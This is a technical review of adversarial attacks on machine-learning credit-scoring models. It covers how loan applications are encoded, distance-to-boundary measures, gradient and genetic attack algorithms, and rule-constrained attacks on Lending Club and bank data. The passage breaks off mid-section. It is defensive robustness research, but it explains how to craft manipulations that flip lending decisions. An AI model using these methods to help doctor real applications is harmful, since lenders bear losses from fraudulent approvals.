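# Realistic constraints on adversarial changes to credit and lending data, and the limits of distance-to-boundary measures

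## How a loan application becomes a model input, and what an attack on it is

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, based on what the lender knows about them. Lenders long relied on scorecards and logistic regression, and many now use machine-learning models, which take an application as a row of numbers and return a score. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to such an input, intended to cause a wrong decision. Researchers often judge a credit model's fragility by the smallest numerical change that turns a rejection into an approval. Many of those changes could never occur, because no form accepts a loan term of 41.3 months and an applicant cannot simply rewrite a credit bureau's file. Some researchers still find the smallest change informative. Others count only changes that an applicant could make, and others would measure what a manipulation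 costs and what it earns.

Lenders bear the loss when a doctored application succeeds. American supervisors expect large banks to know their models' limits, but the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standard. The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as high-risk and requires safeguards against adversarial examples, as the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out. Under a July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, this requirement will apply to new or significantly redesigned systems from 2 December 2027.

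### From form to decision

Lending Club, a US company that matched borrowers with investors online, made its loan records public, and much of the research on attacks against credit models uses them. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from raw record to decision for about 396,000 of these loans. For example, an invented applicant whose figures are close to the medians in that data asks for $12,000 over 36 months to pay off credit cards and states an income of $64,000 a year. The lender then pulls her credit-bureau report, which lists ten open accounts and $11,181 owing on cards and other revolving credit, or 54.8 per cent of her limits. Next, the lender adds two fields of its own, a grade of C1 on a scale from A1 to G5 and an interest rate of 13.33 per cent.

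Two more fields follow by arithmetic. Amount, rate and term fix the monthly instalment through the standard loan formula:

instalment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here P is the amount, r the monthly rate and n the number of months. With P = 12,000, r = 0.1333/12 and n = 36, she would pay about $406 a month. The debt-to-income ratio divides her monthly debt payments by her monthly income. If she already pays $900 a month on other debts, the ratio is 900/5,333, or 16.9 per cent. If she had claimed an income of $80,000, the ratio would have been 13.5 per cent, so one false entry on the form changes two columns of the model's input, income and debt-to-income ratio. An algorithm that edits columns independently can easily produce values for the two that are inconsistent.

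The model takes only numbers as input. Niewzwaag and colleagues code the term as 0 for 36 months and 1 for 60, and they map the 35 grades to the integers 1 to 35, so C1 becomes 11. Loan purpose has no natural order, so they use one-hot encoding, which gives each possible purpose its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Min-max scaling, (x − min)/(max − min), puts every continuous field on a range from 0 to 1. The applicant's $12,000, on a range from $500 to $40,000, becomes 0.29.

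The model computes a score from this row, here the estimated probability that she will repay, and the lender compares the score with a cut-off. If the score is 0.46 and the cut-off is 0.5, the lender rejects her application. The inputs at which the decision switches between rejection and approval form the decision boundary.

### Attacks and distances

An evasion attack changes the input at decision time and leaves the trained model alone. (Poisoning, which corrupts the training data, is a different problem.) Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, give the usual definition, which comes from research on images. Let f be the model, x the original input and y its correct label. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

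‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The first condition keeps the change small, and the second requires the new decision to be wrong. If the model rejects an applicant who would have repaid, and she then gets the loan by exaggerating her income, she has not produced an adversarial example, because the new decision is correct. The lender loses money when the model approves someone who later defaults.

The symbol ε stands for the perturbation budget, the largest change that an attack may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for expressing a change across several columns as one number. Three norms dominate, and they can disagree about the same applicant. Suppose a model uses only two scaled features, income a and credit utilisation u (the share of her credit limits in use), and approves when

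g = 3a − 4u + 0.8 ≥ 0.

An applicant with a = 0.2 and u = 0.6 has g = −1, a rejection. The cheapest way to bring g up to zero depends on the norm:

| Norm | Size of a change | Smallest change in income | Smallest change in utilisation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | none | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| L2 | straight-line length | +0.12 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | +0.143 | −0.143 | 0.143 |

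The last column gives the unconstrained distance, which is the size, in the chosen norm, of the smallest change of any kind that flips the decision. For a linear model, it is the shortfall in g divided by the largest weight for L1 (1/4), the root of the summed squares of the weights for L2 (1/5), or the sum of the weights' sizes for L-infinity (1/7). The norm also affects which pattern of manipulation counts as smallest. Under L1, the applicant changes only the field with the largest weight, whereas under L-infinity, changing a second field doesn't increase the distance as long as that change is no larger than the first. Neural networks have no such simple formula, so an attack algorithm searches for a change that flips the decision, and the true minimum may be smaller than the change it finds.

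No attack on this applicant can succeed with an L2 budget of 0.15, but a competent one will succeed with 0.25. Robust accuracy extends this to a whole test set. It is the share of cases the model still classifies correctly when an attack may alter them within a given budget. It is usually reported with the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked cases that the model ends up misclassifying. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two add up to one only if the attacker starts from cases the model classified correctly.

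*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares more than 200 neural networks for tabular data. Its attacks use an L2 budget of 0.5 by default and target only one class, which for credit is the loans that a lender should reject. On Lending Club loans, the attack reduced one network's accuracy from 69.5 per cent to 7.9 per cent. Low accuracy under attack is solid evidence that a network is vulnerable, since each failure comes with an example of an input it gets wrong, but high accuracy is weaker evidence of robustness because a poor attack also leaves accuracy intact.

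### Four standard attacks

Most attacks in this literature rely on the gradient, which measures how much the model's error changes when each input rises slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every column once, by the full budget, in whichever direction increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, reduces the total change to fit the budget if it has gone over. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for failing to flip the decision. DeepFool treats the boundary as locally flat, steps to the nearest point on it, and repeats until the decision flips.

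On the two-feature model, FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves the applicant to a = 0.3 and u = 0.5, where g is −0.3 and the model still rejects the application. A budget of 0.15 raises g to +0.05, and the model approves it. DeepFool, which has no preset budget, moves the applicant directly to the L2 solution in the table and slightly past it. Niewzwaag and colleagues run PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, targeting the "fully paid" class because defaulters have no reason to look riskier.

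To compute a gradient, an attacker needs the model or a close imitation of it, and an ordinary applicant has neither. Many credit models also lack a useful gradient. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, has transformed credit risk modelling. Despite its name, this method produces a model with no useful gradient for these attacks, because the score stays flat as an input rises and then jumps. Researchers who attack such a model have to search by trial and error, or attack a neural network and hope that the same changes work on the boosted model.

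### Why image assumptions fail

All pixels share one unit and one range, typically 0 to 255, and slightly changing many of them leaves a picture looking the same. Image researchers can therefore assume that nobody would notice a change with a small norm. This assumption fails for loan applications in several ways.

The columns of a loan dataset have different units, so the same change in scaled values can mean very different changes in the original ones. On the raw ranges that Niewzwaag and colleagues report, an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows a change of $3,950 in the loan amount, 2.6 percentage points in the interest rate, 89 points in credit utilisation and about $870,000 in annual income. The income figure is so large because one borrower in the data has an income of $8.7 million, which stretches the scale. The team filters out implausible values before scaling, which should reduce the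 more extreme of these figures. Still, the dollar value of 0.1 depends on which extreme borrowers the analyst keeps, so two studies with the same ε may allow quite different misstatements.

Categorical fields cause the opposite problem. When an applicant changes her stated purpose from a car to debt consolidation, one column of the one-hot encoding drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, a distance of 2 in L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L-infinity. A budget of 0.1 therefore rules out one of the easiest edits on the form while allowing a sizeable change to the loan amount. An unconstrained gradient attack will also set a purpose column to 0.1, which corresponds to no possible application. Niewzwaag and colleagues avoid such fractional values by freezing the categorical columns in their gradient attacks, but this also excludes the easy edits.

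The numerical size of a change is also a poor guide to its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an employment status that changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field differs, but the new row describes a riskier borrower, whom a lender may rightly turn down. A modest rise in income can raise suspicion if it doesn't fit the applicant's job or declared expenses. Detection also depends on what the lender checks, so a $20,000 overstatement may pass if nobody reads the payslip, even though a $2,000 one fails when someone does.

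### Performance measures and public data

These studies often measure ordinary performance with ROC AUC and PR-AUC. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision (the share of predicted defaults that are real) against recall (the share of real defaults that the model catches). It is more informative than ROC AUC when defaults are rare.

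Neither measure depends on a cut-off, but an applicant gains only by crossing one. When Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked a logistic regression with FGSM, changing only fields they judged an applicant could manipulate, its ROC AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.862. The number of loans it marked as likely defaults, which would affect a lender more directly, fell from about 17,200 to 15,900.

Four public datasets supply most of the credit examples:

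| Dataset | Records | Features | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (Lending Club) | 1,220,092 | 28 | 20% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 10 | 6.7% |
| HELOC | about 10,500 | 23 | about half |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | 30% |

LCLD is the Lending Club data as prepared for robustness research. Simonetto and colleagues cut the original 151 columns to 28 features, which one-hot encoding expands to 47. According to their appendix, every record is a loan that Lending Club approved, so applicants it turned away are missing. The label records whether the borrower repaid or the company wrote the loan off. Their main text refers to accepted and rejected requests, but a "rejection" in experiments on LCLD is a model's prediction that someone who received a loan would default.

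Simonetto and colleagues also warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data contain leakage, which means that some columns reveal the outcome and make prediction trivial. Niewzwaag and colleagues, using a different extract, report a clean ROC AUC of about 0.90. That looks high, because models restricted to what a lender knows at application time more often score near 0.7. Leakage may be the reason, though this has not been proven. Koklev uses another version, with eight features and a test set of later loans, so Lending Club results from different papers are rarely comparable.

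Give Me Some Credit comes from a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, and its label marks borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Its features mostly describe payment history and debt burden. They include no loan amount or interest rate, so an attack doesn't have to keep an instalment consistent with them. HELOC, which the scoring company FICO released for a contest on explainable models, covers applications for credit lines secured on a home. Nearly all its features come from credit-bureau files. Missing information is coded as negative numbers such as −9, and an attack that doesn't handle these codes separately will treat them as ordinary quantities.

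German Credit is the oldest and smallest of the four datasets. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition, dates the loans to 1973–1975, notes that the sample heavily over-represents bad credits, and warns of severe coding errors in the version that most researchers use. Unlike the other three, German Credit has a cost matrix. The matrix, supplied on the repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* page, makes accepting a bad customer five times as costly as turning away a good one.

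## The case for measuring unconstrained distance

Researchers who measure the smallest flipping change of any kind know that many such changes are impossible. They can defend the measure all the same, and the core of the defence is a short piece of logic. The unconstrained distance is the size of the smallest flipping change. The constrained distance is the size of the smallest one that is also feasible, meaning that it respects the data rules and the attacker's limits. Striking items off a list can raise its minimum or leave it alone, but cannot lower it. So

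unconstrained distance ≤ constrained distance,

whatever the constraints are. If no feasible change flips the decision, the constrained distance is infinite and the inequality still holds.

The applicant with the two-feature model, whose scaled income was 0.2 and utilisation 0.6, had an L2 distance of 0.20. She needs a rise of 0.33 if she can change only her income, or a fall of 0.25 if she can change only her utilisation. No constraint on her changes can reduce the distance below 0.20. A lender who is confident that nobody can move an application by more than 0.15 therefore doesn't need to worry about this one, or to settle which fields are fixed. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, describe their aim as "a guaranteed worst-case lower-bound", and they deliberately put no limit on what the attacker knows.

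The argument holds only if both distances and the lender's estimate of what an attacker can do use the same norm and scaling. That estimate is awkward for categorical fields. Changing the loan purpose, for example, counts as a change of 1 in the L-infinity norm, so an unconstrained distance of 0.3 does not rule out a successful attack that changes it.

### Why a list of constraints is a risky starting point

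Lists of changeable fields differ even between teams that use the same lender's data. Niewzwaag and colleagues let their attacks alter annual income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, credit utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. Their list omits the loan amount and term, which the applicant chooses herself, but includes two figures that normally come from a credit bureau. Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, single out the loan-to-income ratio as an easy target because an applicant can shift it by rounding either number. Of the two teams' tests, only the second covers an applicant who asks for a smaller loan to get under a threshold, whereas the unconstrained distance covers her whichever list is used.

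Attackers may also be able to change fields that an analyst has marked as fixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Microfinance* (Paul, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from BRAC University in Bangladesh, lists synthetic identities among the threats to small lenders. Someone who applies under an invented identity doesn't need to edit a birth date or a credit history, because the identity comes with its own. Clerical errors can also alter fields that an attacker can't, and a lower bound on the unconstrained distance holds for them too.

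### Computing the distance

The three divisions that gave the two-feature applicant her distances are cases of one formula. For any linear scorecard g(x) = w·x + b,

distance in Lₚ = |g(x)| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The numerator is the margin, the amount by which the applicant misses or clears the cut-off. The denominator is the dual norm of the weights. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality. A change r alters the score by w·r, which is at most ‖w‖_q times the size of r, so closing a gap of |g(x)| takes a change of size at least |g(x)|/‖w‖_q. A change in the right direction achieves this minimum exactly.

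Logistic regression is linear in the log-odds, so the same formula applies. An applicant with a score of 0.46 and a cut-off of 0.5 falls short by ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16. If the weights have an L2 norm of 2, her distance is 0.08. Raising the cut-off to 0.6 increases the shortfall to 0.57 and the distance to 0.28, with no change to the model.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the linear formula repeatedly, with the gradient ∇f of the score f at the current point in place of the weights. Each step is

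r = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂².

Suppose the two-feature applicant faces the curved score f = 3a − 5u² + 0.2, which again gives her −1. The first step is 0.149 long and raises her score to −0.09. A second raises it to about −0.001, and the total change settles at 0.165. This is slightly more than the true minimum of 0.164 because each step aims for the nearest point from where the last one ended, not from where she began. DeepFool then extends the total change by 2 per cent to make sure it crosses the boundary.

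The excess is trivial here, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that it always will be. DeepFool is fast, however. On a 2015 laptop, it took 50 milliseconds per image on a small fully connected network, the type of model they tested that is most similar to a credit model. An earlier optimisation method took more than two seconds.

Tree ensembles need a different approach because their scores move in jumps. Suppose one tree adds 1 if income is at least $70,000 and subtracts 1 otherwise, while another adds 0.5 if utilisation is below 50 per cent and subtracts 0.5 otherwise. The lender approves at zero or above. An applicant with an income of $64,000 and utilisation of 54.8 per cent scores −1.5. Cutting her utilisation below 50 per cent raises her score only to −0.5, whereas raising her income to $70,000 brings it to +0.5, so the smallest change that flips the decision is an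 extra $6,000 of income. The score is constant within each region between thresholds, so the number of regions is finite, but with hundreds of trees there are far too many to check one by one.

Kantchelian and colleagues turn the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values. One yes-or-no variable stands for each threshold ("income is below $70,000"), and another variable stands for each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree. Three sets of constraints tie them together:

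- Answers about the same field must agree, so an income below $70,000 is also below $90,000.
- Each tree has exactly one active leaf, and it must match the answers along its path.
- The values of the active leaves must add up to a flipped decision.

The solver then minimises the distance from the applicant to the chosen region. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the programme has no solution, no adversarial example exists for that input.

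Computing the exact distance can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding some input that a tree ensemble accepts is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, the solver handled ordinary boosted trees and random forests (which average many independently grown trees), but it had not finished after a day on a boosted model that they had hardened against attack. Credit data can be easier to handle. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, ran the same kind of programme on six datasets, including German Credit, and needed between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds per model. Boosted trees took roughly a tenth as long as random forests, which helps lenders because they use boosting widely.

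### Exact distances, certificates and attacks

Papers on robustness report three kinds of number under similar names. An exact distance is the size of the smallest change that flips the decision. A certified lower bound is a radius within which the decision provably stays the same. An attack gives an upper bound, because the boundary is no farther away than the changed application that crossed it.

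The lower-bound argument works only with an exact distance or a certificate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that, on the small digit network, FGSM needed an average change of 0.39, relative to the size of the image, while DeepFool needed 0.11. Treating the FGSM figure as the distance would have made the network seem more than three times as robust as it was, and a feasible attack could succeed well below the supposed lower bound. The best solution a solver finds before it runs out of time is also only an upper bound, and Kantchelian and colleagues could report only such a bound for their hardened model.

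Certificates for neural networks often come from randomised smoothing, which *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) uses alongside attacks. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, averages the model's outputs, and uses the average to calculate a radius within which, with high probability, the decision cannot change. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a lender who deploys the original gets no guarantee from it.

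Nanda and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the estimates on image classifiers built on logistic regression, where distances can be calculated exactly. For each of 151 groups of images, they checked whether the group lay closer to the boundary than the other images. The results from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack each matched the exact calculation for 125 groups, and those from smoothing matched it for 101. The estimates are decent guides to which inputs are more fragile, but each attack gave the wrong result for 26 groups even on the simplest kind of model, and the estimates are unlikely to be more accurate for neural networks.

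### How credit studies use the measure

Sarkar and colleagues describe their work as the first study of attacks and defences for deep learning in financial services. They trained a neural network on 421,095 Lending Club applications from 2015 to predict the loan grade, from A to G, which sets the interest rate. Moving up one grade can lower a borrower's rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. The network was right 94.5 per cent of the time. The attacks could alter all 44 of its continuous inputs, and an average change of 1.3 per cent per feature was enough to produce a wrong grade in 95 per cent of cases.

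That number is striking and fair as a description of the network, but much weaker as a description of what borrowers could do. The inputs included the FICO credit score, which applicants cannot simply write in, and 1.3 per cent of a score of 700 is about nine points. The count also covers any wrong grade, including a worse one. Sarkar and colleagues added a test closer to real misreporting, in which the attacker has no access to the gradient and changes the loan-to-income ratio alone or with one other feature. They report that the one-feature version performed "quite well" and the two-feature version significantly better, so some of the fragility remains when the changes are constrained. They called for research into which changes are feasible and what misreporting costs.

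Later studies tend to fix a budget and then restrict the attack in some way. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, combines an L-infinity budget of 0.05 with rules that keep immutable fields fixed and every other field within its valid range. PGD lowered the ROC AUC of a credit-default model from 0.735 to 0.658. In a sweep over budgets, the AUC was about 0.71 at a budget of 0.01 and 0.56 at 0.10. Baviskar acknowledges that the rules apply mostly to one feature at a time and do not capture links between fields.

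Expected portfolio loss rose by about 5 per cent in the same experiment. The formula multiplies each loan's probability of default by the amount at stake. That probability appears to be the model's own prediction, and if so, an applicant who successfully disguised her risk would lower expected loss. The attack was untargeted, so the rise probably came from good borrowers whose predicted risk it increased.

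Paul and colleagues use an unconstrained attack as a stress test alongside a constrained one. Both have a budget of 0.03 on scaled numeric features, but only the constrained attack must keep categorical fields valid. The constrained attack cut a neural network's accuracy from 89.9 to 69.9 per cent, and the unconstrained one cut it to 67.4 per cent. The unconstrained attack therefore overstated the damage to this network by only 2.5 percentage points.

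The thesis also says it will report, where available, a "certified robustness margin", defined as the minimum change that reverses a decision. That is an exact distance, but the smoothing used for certification gives only a lower bound on it. The thesis's results for trees also warrant caution. An attack described as optimal reduced one boosted model's accuracy to 55.6 per cent, but HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, reduced it to 46.9 per cent. Under the same limits, a truly optimal attack would have reduced accuracy at least as much as HopSkipJump did, so either the limits differed or the search stopped short of the optimum.

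### Comparability across datasets

Measuring unconstrained distance requires no knowledge of lending, so an analyst can run the same code on any table of numbers. The analyst also does not have to choose a budget ε in advance. Once every test case has a distance, the analyst can calculate robust accuracy for any ε.

The resulting numbers are hard to compare across datasets, even when the procedure is the same. Gerlach and colleagues searched for the L-infinity budget at which attacks succeeded against 10 per cent of the cases that a random forest had classified correctly. The budget was 0.06 on German Credit and 0.00015, about 400 times smaller, on a dataset of fraudulent transactions. The fraud model may really be that fragile, or a few extreme values may have compressed most records into a very small part of the scale.

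Scaling matters just as much. Baviskar standardises numeric features, which typically means dividing by the standard deviation. On the raw Lending Club incomes that Niewzwaag and colleagues describe, a standardised budget of 0.05 would allow a change of about $3,100, against about $435,000 under min-max scaling. Baviskar cites Kantchelian and colleagues as precedent for 0.05, but they search for minimal distances, and the budget they use in training is 28 changed pixels. Comparisons are reliable when the models share one dataset, prepared in the same way.

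### When the floor is too low to help

A valid lower bound can still be useless to a lender. If the unconstrained distance is 0.01, the constrained distance might be 0.02 or infinite, and the lender would want to respond differently to each. When Niewzwaag and colleagues tuned their budget with unconstrained attacks, PGD at 0.1 lowered the ROC AUC from about 0.90 to 0.74, compared with about 0.86 when they attacked only fields an applicant could manipulate. How loose the bound is depends largely on how heavily the model relies on fields the attacker cannot change.

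Defenders of the measure can reply that it works as a screen. The analyst computes the unconstrained distance for every case, sets aside those too far from the boundary for any attacker to cross it, and considers constraints only for the rest. Tree models suit this approach well because the programme of Kantchelian and colleagues accepts extra rules, such as requiring exactly one loan purpose. Whether training a model on unconstrained attacks also protects it against feasible ones is a separate question.

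The share of cases that the screen clears varies widely between datasets. On German Credit, Gerlach and colleagues found that a random forest tuned for both accuracy and robustness had an accuracy of 73 per cent, which fell to 70 per cent under attack with a budget of 0.06. The screen would therefore clear nearly all the cases that the model got right. On the fraud data, accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent at a budget of 0.00015, so the screen would clear very few. Almost every case would then depend on the list of constraints, and such lists contain errors.

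## The case for counting only feasible changes

The lender's software assembles the row of numbers that the model scores, so an applicant can't submit a row that no application could produce. A change that leads to such a row is not an attack, however small it is. Some records may arrive by other routes, such as a broker's data feed, but a lender can check their ranges, codes and totals before the model scores them. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that automated systems and domain experts often catch invalid records easily. People who hold this view accept that the unconstrained distance is a lower bound, but they deny that it measures fragility, because it may be the size of a change that nobody can make.

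Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, came to the view that only feasible changes should count while testing a real system that decides whether customers of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, may overdraw their accounts. The system passes rejected requests to an employee but approves the others automatically, so no employee reviews a manipulated request that is approved. Three standard attacks flipped many of the system's decisions without producing a single valid request, and the team called these results false positives.

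The argument for counting only feasible changes holds for rules that come from how the lender constructs each row of data, such as the instalment formula, and for rules its software enforces, such as a list of permitted loan terms. It doesn't hold for patterns that merely fit most past borrowers, and much of the dispute over feasible attacks is about such patterns.

### The constrained problem

Ghamizi and colleagues start from an application x that the model classifies correctly. They look for the changed application x′ that minimises

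‖x′ − x‖ₚ

subject to three conditions:

- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the decision flips;
- x′ satisfies φ, a formula that joins all the data rules;
- x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every immutable feature i.

The minimum, called the constrained distance, can be infinite even for a very simple model. The two-feature applicant from earlier, with scaled income 0.2 and utilisation 0.6, needs a scaled income of 0.533 to be approved if she can't change her utilisation. If the rules also cap scaled income at 0.5, the best score she can reach is 3(0.5) − 4(0.6) + 0.8 = −0.1, so no feasible change gets her the loan.

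In the bank's system, an attacker can change 16 of the 46 features. The other 30 include figures that the bank sets and totals that build up over time. An attack that works for one customer may therefore be impossible for another whose fixed values differ. The request must also remain an overdraft, with an amount above the account balance.

### A grammar for lending rules

A confidentiality agreement prevented Ghamizi and colleagues from publishing the bank's rules, but they did publish the small language in which they wrote them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, extended it. In their version, an expression is a constant, a feature, a feature's value in the original application, or any combination of these by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A rule compares two expressions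 or restricts a feature to a list of values, and "and" and "or" join rules together. These lending examples all fit:

| Kind of rule | In words | As a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The lender offers $500 to $40,000 | amount ≥ 500 and amount ≤ 40,000 |
| Category | Loans run for 36 or 60 months | term ∈ {36, 60} |
| Integer | The bank grades customers from 1 to 10 | risk level ∈ {1, 2, …, 10} |
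| Order | Open accounts cannot outnumber all accounts | open accounts ≤ total accounts |
| Ratio | A false income leaves actual debt payments unchanged | ratio × income = original ratio × original income |

The ratio rule needs the original values because the row doesn't contain the debt payments. When an attack raises the applicant's stated income, the rule forces her ratio down, just as the lender's calculation would.

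The instalment depends on the loan amount, the interest rate and the term. At 13.33 per cent over 36 months, the monthly instalment is the amount multiplied by 0.033853, or $406.24 for a $12,000 loan. An attack that lowers the amount to $10,000 must also lower the instalment to $338.53. If it leaves the old instalment in place, the instalment is $67.71 too high, and no application could have produced the record.

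The language has no operation for powers, and the term appears in the formula as an exponent. Since there are only two terms, "or" gets round the problem. With the rate fixed at 13.33 per cent, the rule becomes

(term = 36 and instalment = 0.033853 × amount) or (term = 60 and instalment = 0.022922 × amount).

For LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues set 94 bounds using the lowest and highest values in the training data. They also wrote ten relations between features, seven of them non-linear, and treated the 19 features that Lending Club controls as immutable.

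### Genetic search: CoEvA2 and MoEvA2

An attack can flip a decision or obey the rules fairly easily, but doing both at once is hard. Ghamizi and colleagues built CoEvA2 for this purpose. It is a genetic algorithm, which means that it keeps the better candidates in a population, recombines them and repeats:

1. It creates 40 candidates by giving the mutable features random values within their bounds and categories. All other features keep their original values.
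2. It gives each candidate a fitness score.
3. It compares candidates in pairs and discards the worse of each pair.
4. It combines the survivors into new candidates and alters each mutable feature of these with a probability of 1 in 16.
5. After 10,000 generations, it returns the candidates that obey every rule.

The fitness score combines four objectives, and lower is better:

fitness = 2p + d + 100/amount + 1,000v

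Here p is the model's probability of rejection, the correct class; d is the L2 distance from the original request; and v is the average rule violation on a normalised scale. The third term favours large overdrafts because an attacker gains that money at the bank's expense.

The weights reflect the bank's priorities. Take two candidates that request the same amount. The first obeys every rule, with p = 0.40 and d = 0.9, and scores 1.7 before the amount term. The second is closer to the original and more effective against the model, with p = 0.05 and d = 0.3, but its average violation is 0.01, so it scores 10.4 and ranks below the first. CoEvA2 still allows rule-breaking candidates in the population because the search may pass through invalid records on the way from one valid record to another.

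Keeping the distance small also helps the search find records that obey the rules. When the team removed the distance term, the search found no valid records. The original request satisfies every rule, and candidates far from it are likely to break some. So distance can help guide the search even for someone who rejects it as a measure of fragility.

CoEvA2 needs the model's probabilities but not its internal structure, so it works on the bank's random forest. It is slow, and a run on 4,000 requests took about 24 days on six processor cores, or nearly nine minutes per request. Each request takes about 400,000 evaluations, from 40 candidates over 10,000 generations. A bank testing its own model can run that many, but an ordinary customer could not submit so many requests.

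MoEvA2, from Simonetto and colleagues, drops the weights and the overdraft term and treats the model's score, the distance and the total rule violation as separate objectives. One candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. If one has the better score and the other the smaller distance, neither beats the other, and the algorithm is designed to keep a varied set of such candidates. An attack succeeds when the score falls below the cut-off, the distance is within the budget and the violation is zero. MoEvA2 starts from identical copies of the original application, which worked better in trials than starting from random candidates because the copies already satisfy the rules.

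### Gradient attacks with penalties and repair

Gradient attacks are much faster, but plain projected gradient descent (PGD) ignores the rules. The simplest remedy is post-hoc filtering, running the attack unchanged and discarding invalid results, but this may leave none. Simonetto and colleagues also tried running PGD and then using a mathematical solver to find a nearby record that obeyed the rules. Either the model no longer misclassified the corrected record or the solver found no solution within the budget.

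Their own method, C-PGD, builds the rules into the quantity that PGD maximises:

model's error − sum of penalties

Each penalty measures how far a record is from satisfying one rule. A term of 41.3 months has a penalty of 5.3, its distance from the nearest permitted value. A record with twelve open accounts but only ten accounts in total has a penalty of 2, and the mismatched instalment gives 67.71. The attack works on scaled values, so the actual numbers are smaller. Rules joined by "and" add their penalties, while rules joined by "or" take the smaller one.

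Some penalties, including the one for the instalment, have shapes that make the gradient unreliable. C-PGD leaves these penalties out of the sum and instead corrects the fields after each step so that the record satisfies the data rules. Repairing a record during the attack in this way is called in-attack projection.

The method can still fail when there are many rules. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 relations between features, C-PGD found no valid attack on a neural network, while MoEvA2 succeeded in every case. Simonetto and colleagues attribute C-PGD's failure to the penalties, whose gradients can point in different or even opposite directions.

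Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, traced C-PGD's low success to its fixed schedule of step sizes, its indifference to whether the attack was making progress, its lack of rule checks between steps and its single starting point. (The 2021 description does include a repair at each step, so the criticism of the missing checks is puzzling.) Their replacement, CAPGD, changes all four:

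- It starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls, for example when fewer than 75 per cent of recent steps have improved the objective.
- Each move carries over part of the previous one, which helps the attack to keep going in a useful direction.
- After each step, it recomputes every feature that a rule defines by an equation. If the amount drops to $10,000, the instalment becomes $338.53.
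- It runs once from the original application and once from a random point within the budget.

Removing the repair weakened the attack only on LCLD, the one dataset of the four that the paper describes as having non-linear rules. The repair runs after the attack has trimmed the change to fit the distance limit, and recomputing a field can push the change back over that limit. A final check therefore has to cover distance as well as validity.

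Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines a fast method, CAPGD, with a slower one, MoEvA2. It sets aside the cases that the model already gets wrong, attacks the rest with CAPGD, and uses MoEvA2 only on those that CAPGD fails to flip. An attack succeeds only if the result obeys the rules, causes a wrong decision and stays within the budget, so an invalid result counts as a failed attack.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses CAA and CAPGD partly because they come with curated datasets and rules. Reusing these saves researchers a lot of work, but a mistake in the LCLD rules will carry over into later studies.

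Categorical fields need their own repair after an attack. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual one, which is used in AURORA, the paper's open-source testing tool. The tool rounds whole-number fields and sets the highest column in each one-hot group to 1 and the others to 0. Suppose an attack moves the loan purpose from "car" towards "debt consolidation" but stops with 0.7 in the "car" column and 0.4 in the "debt consolidation" column. The repair restores "car", so this part of the attack has no effect.

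### CaFA: rules mined from data

All these attacks require someone to write down the rules that link features. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts the rules from a sample of data. It attacks neural networks in three stages.

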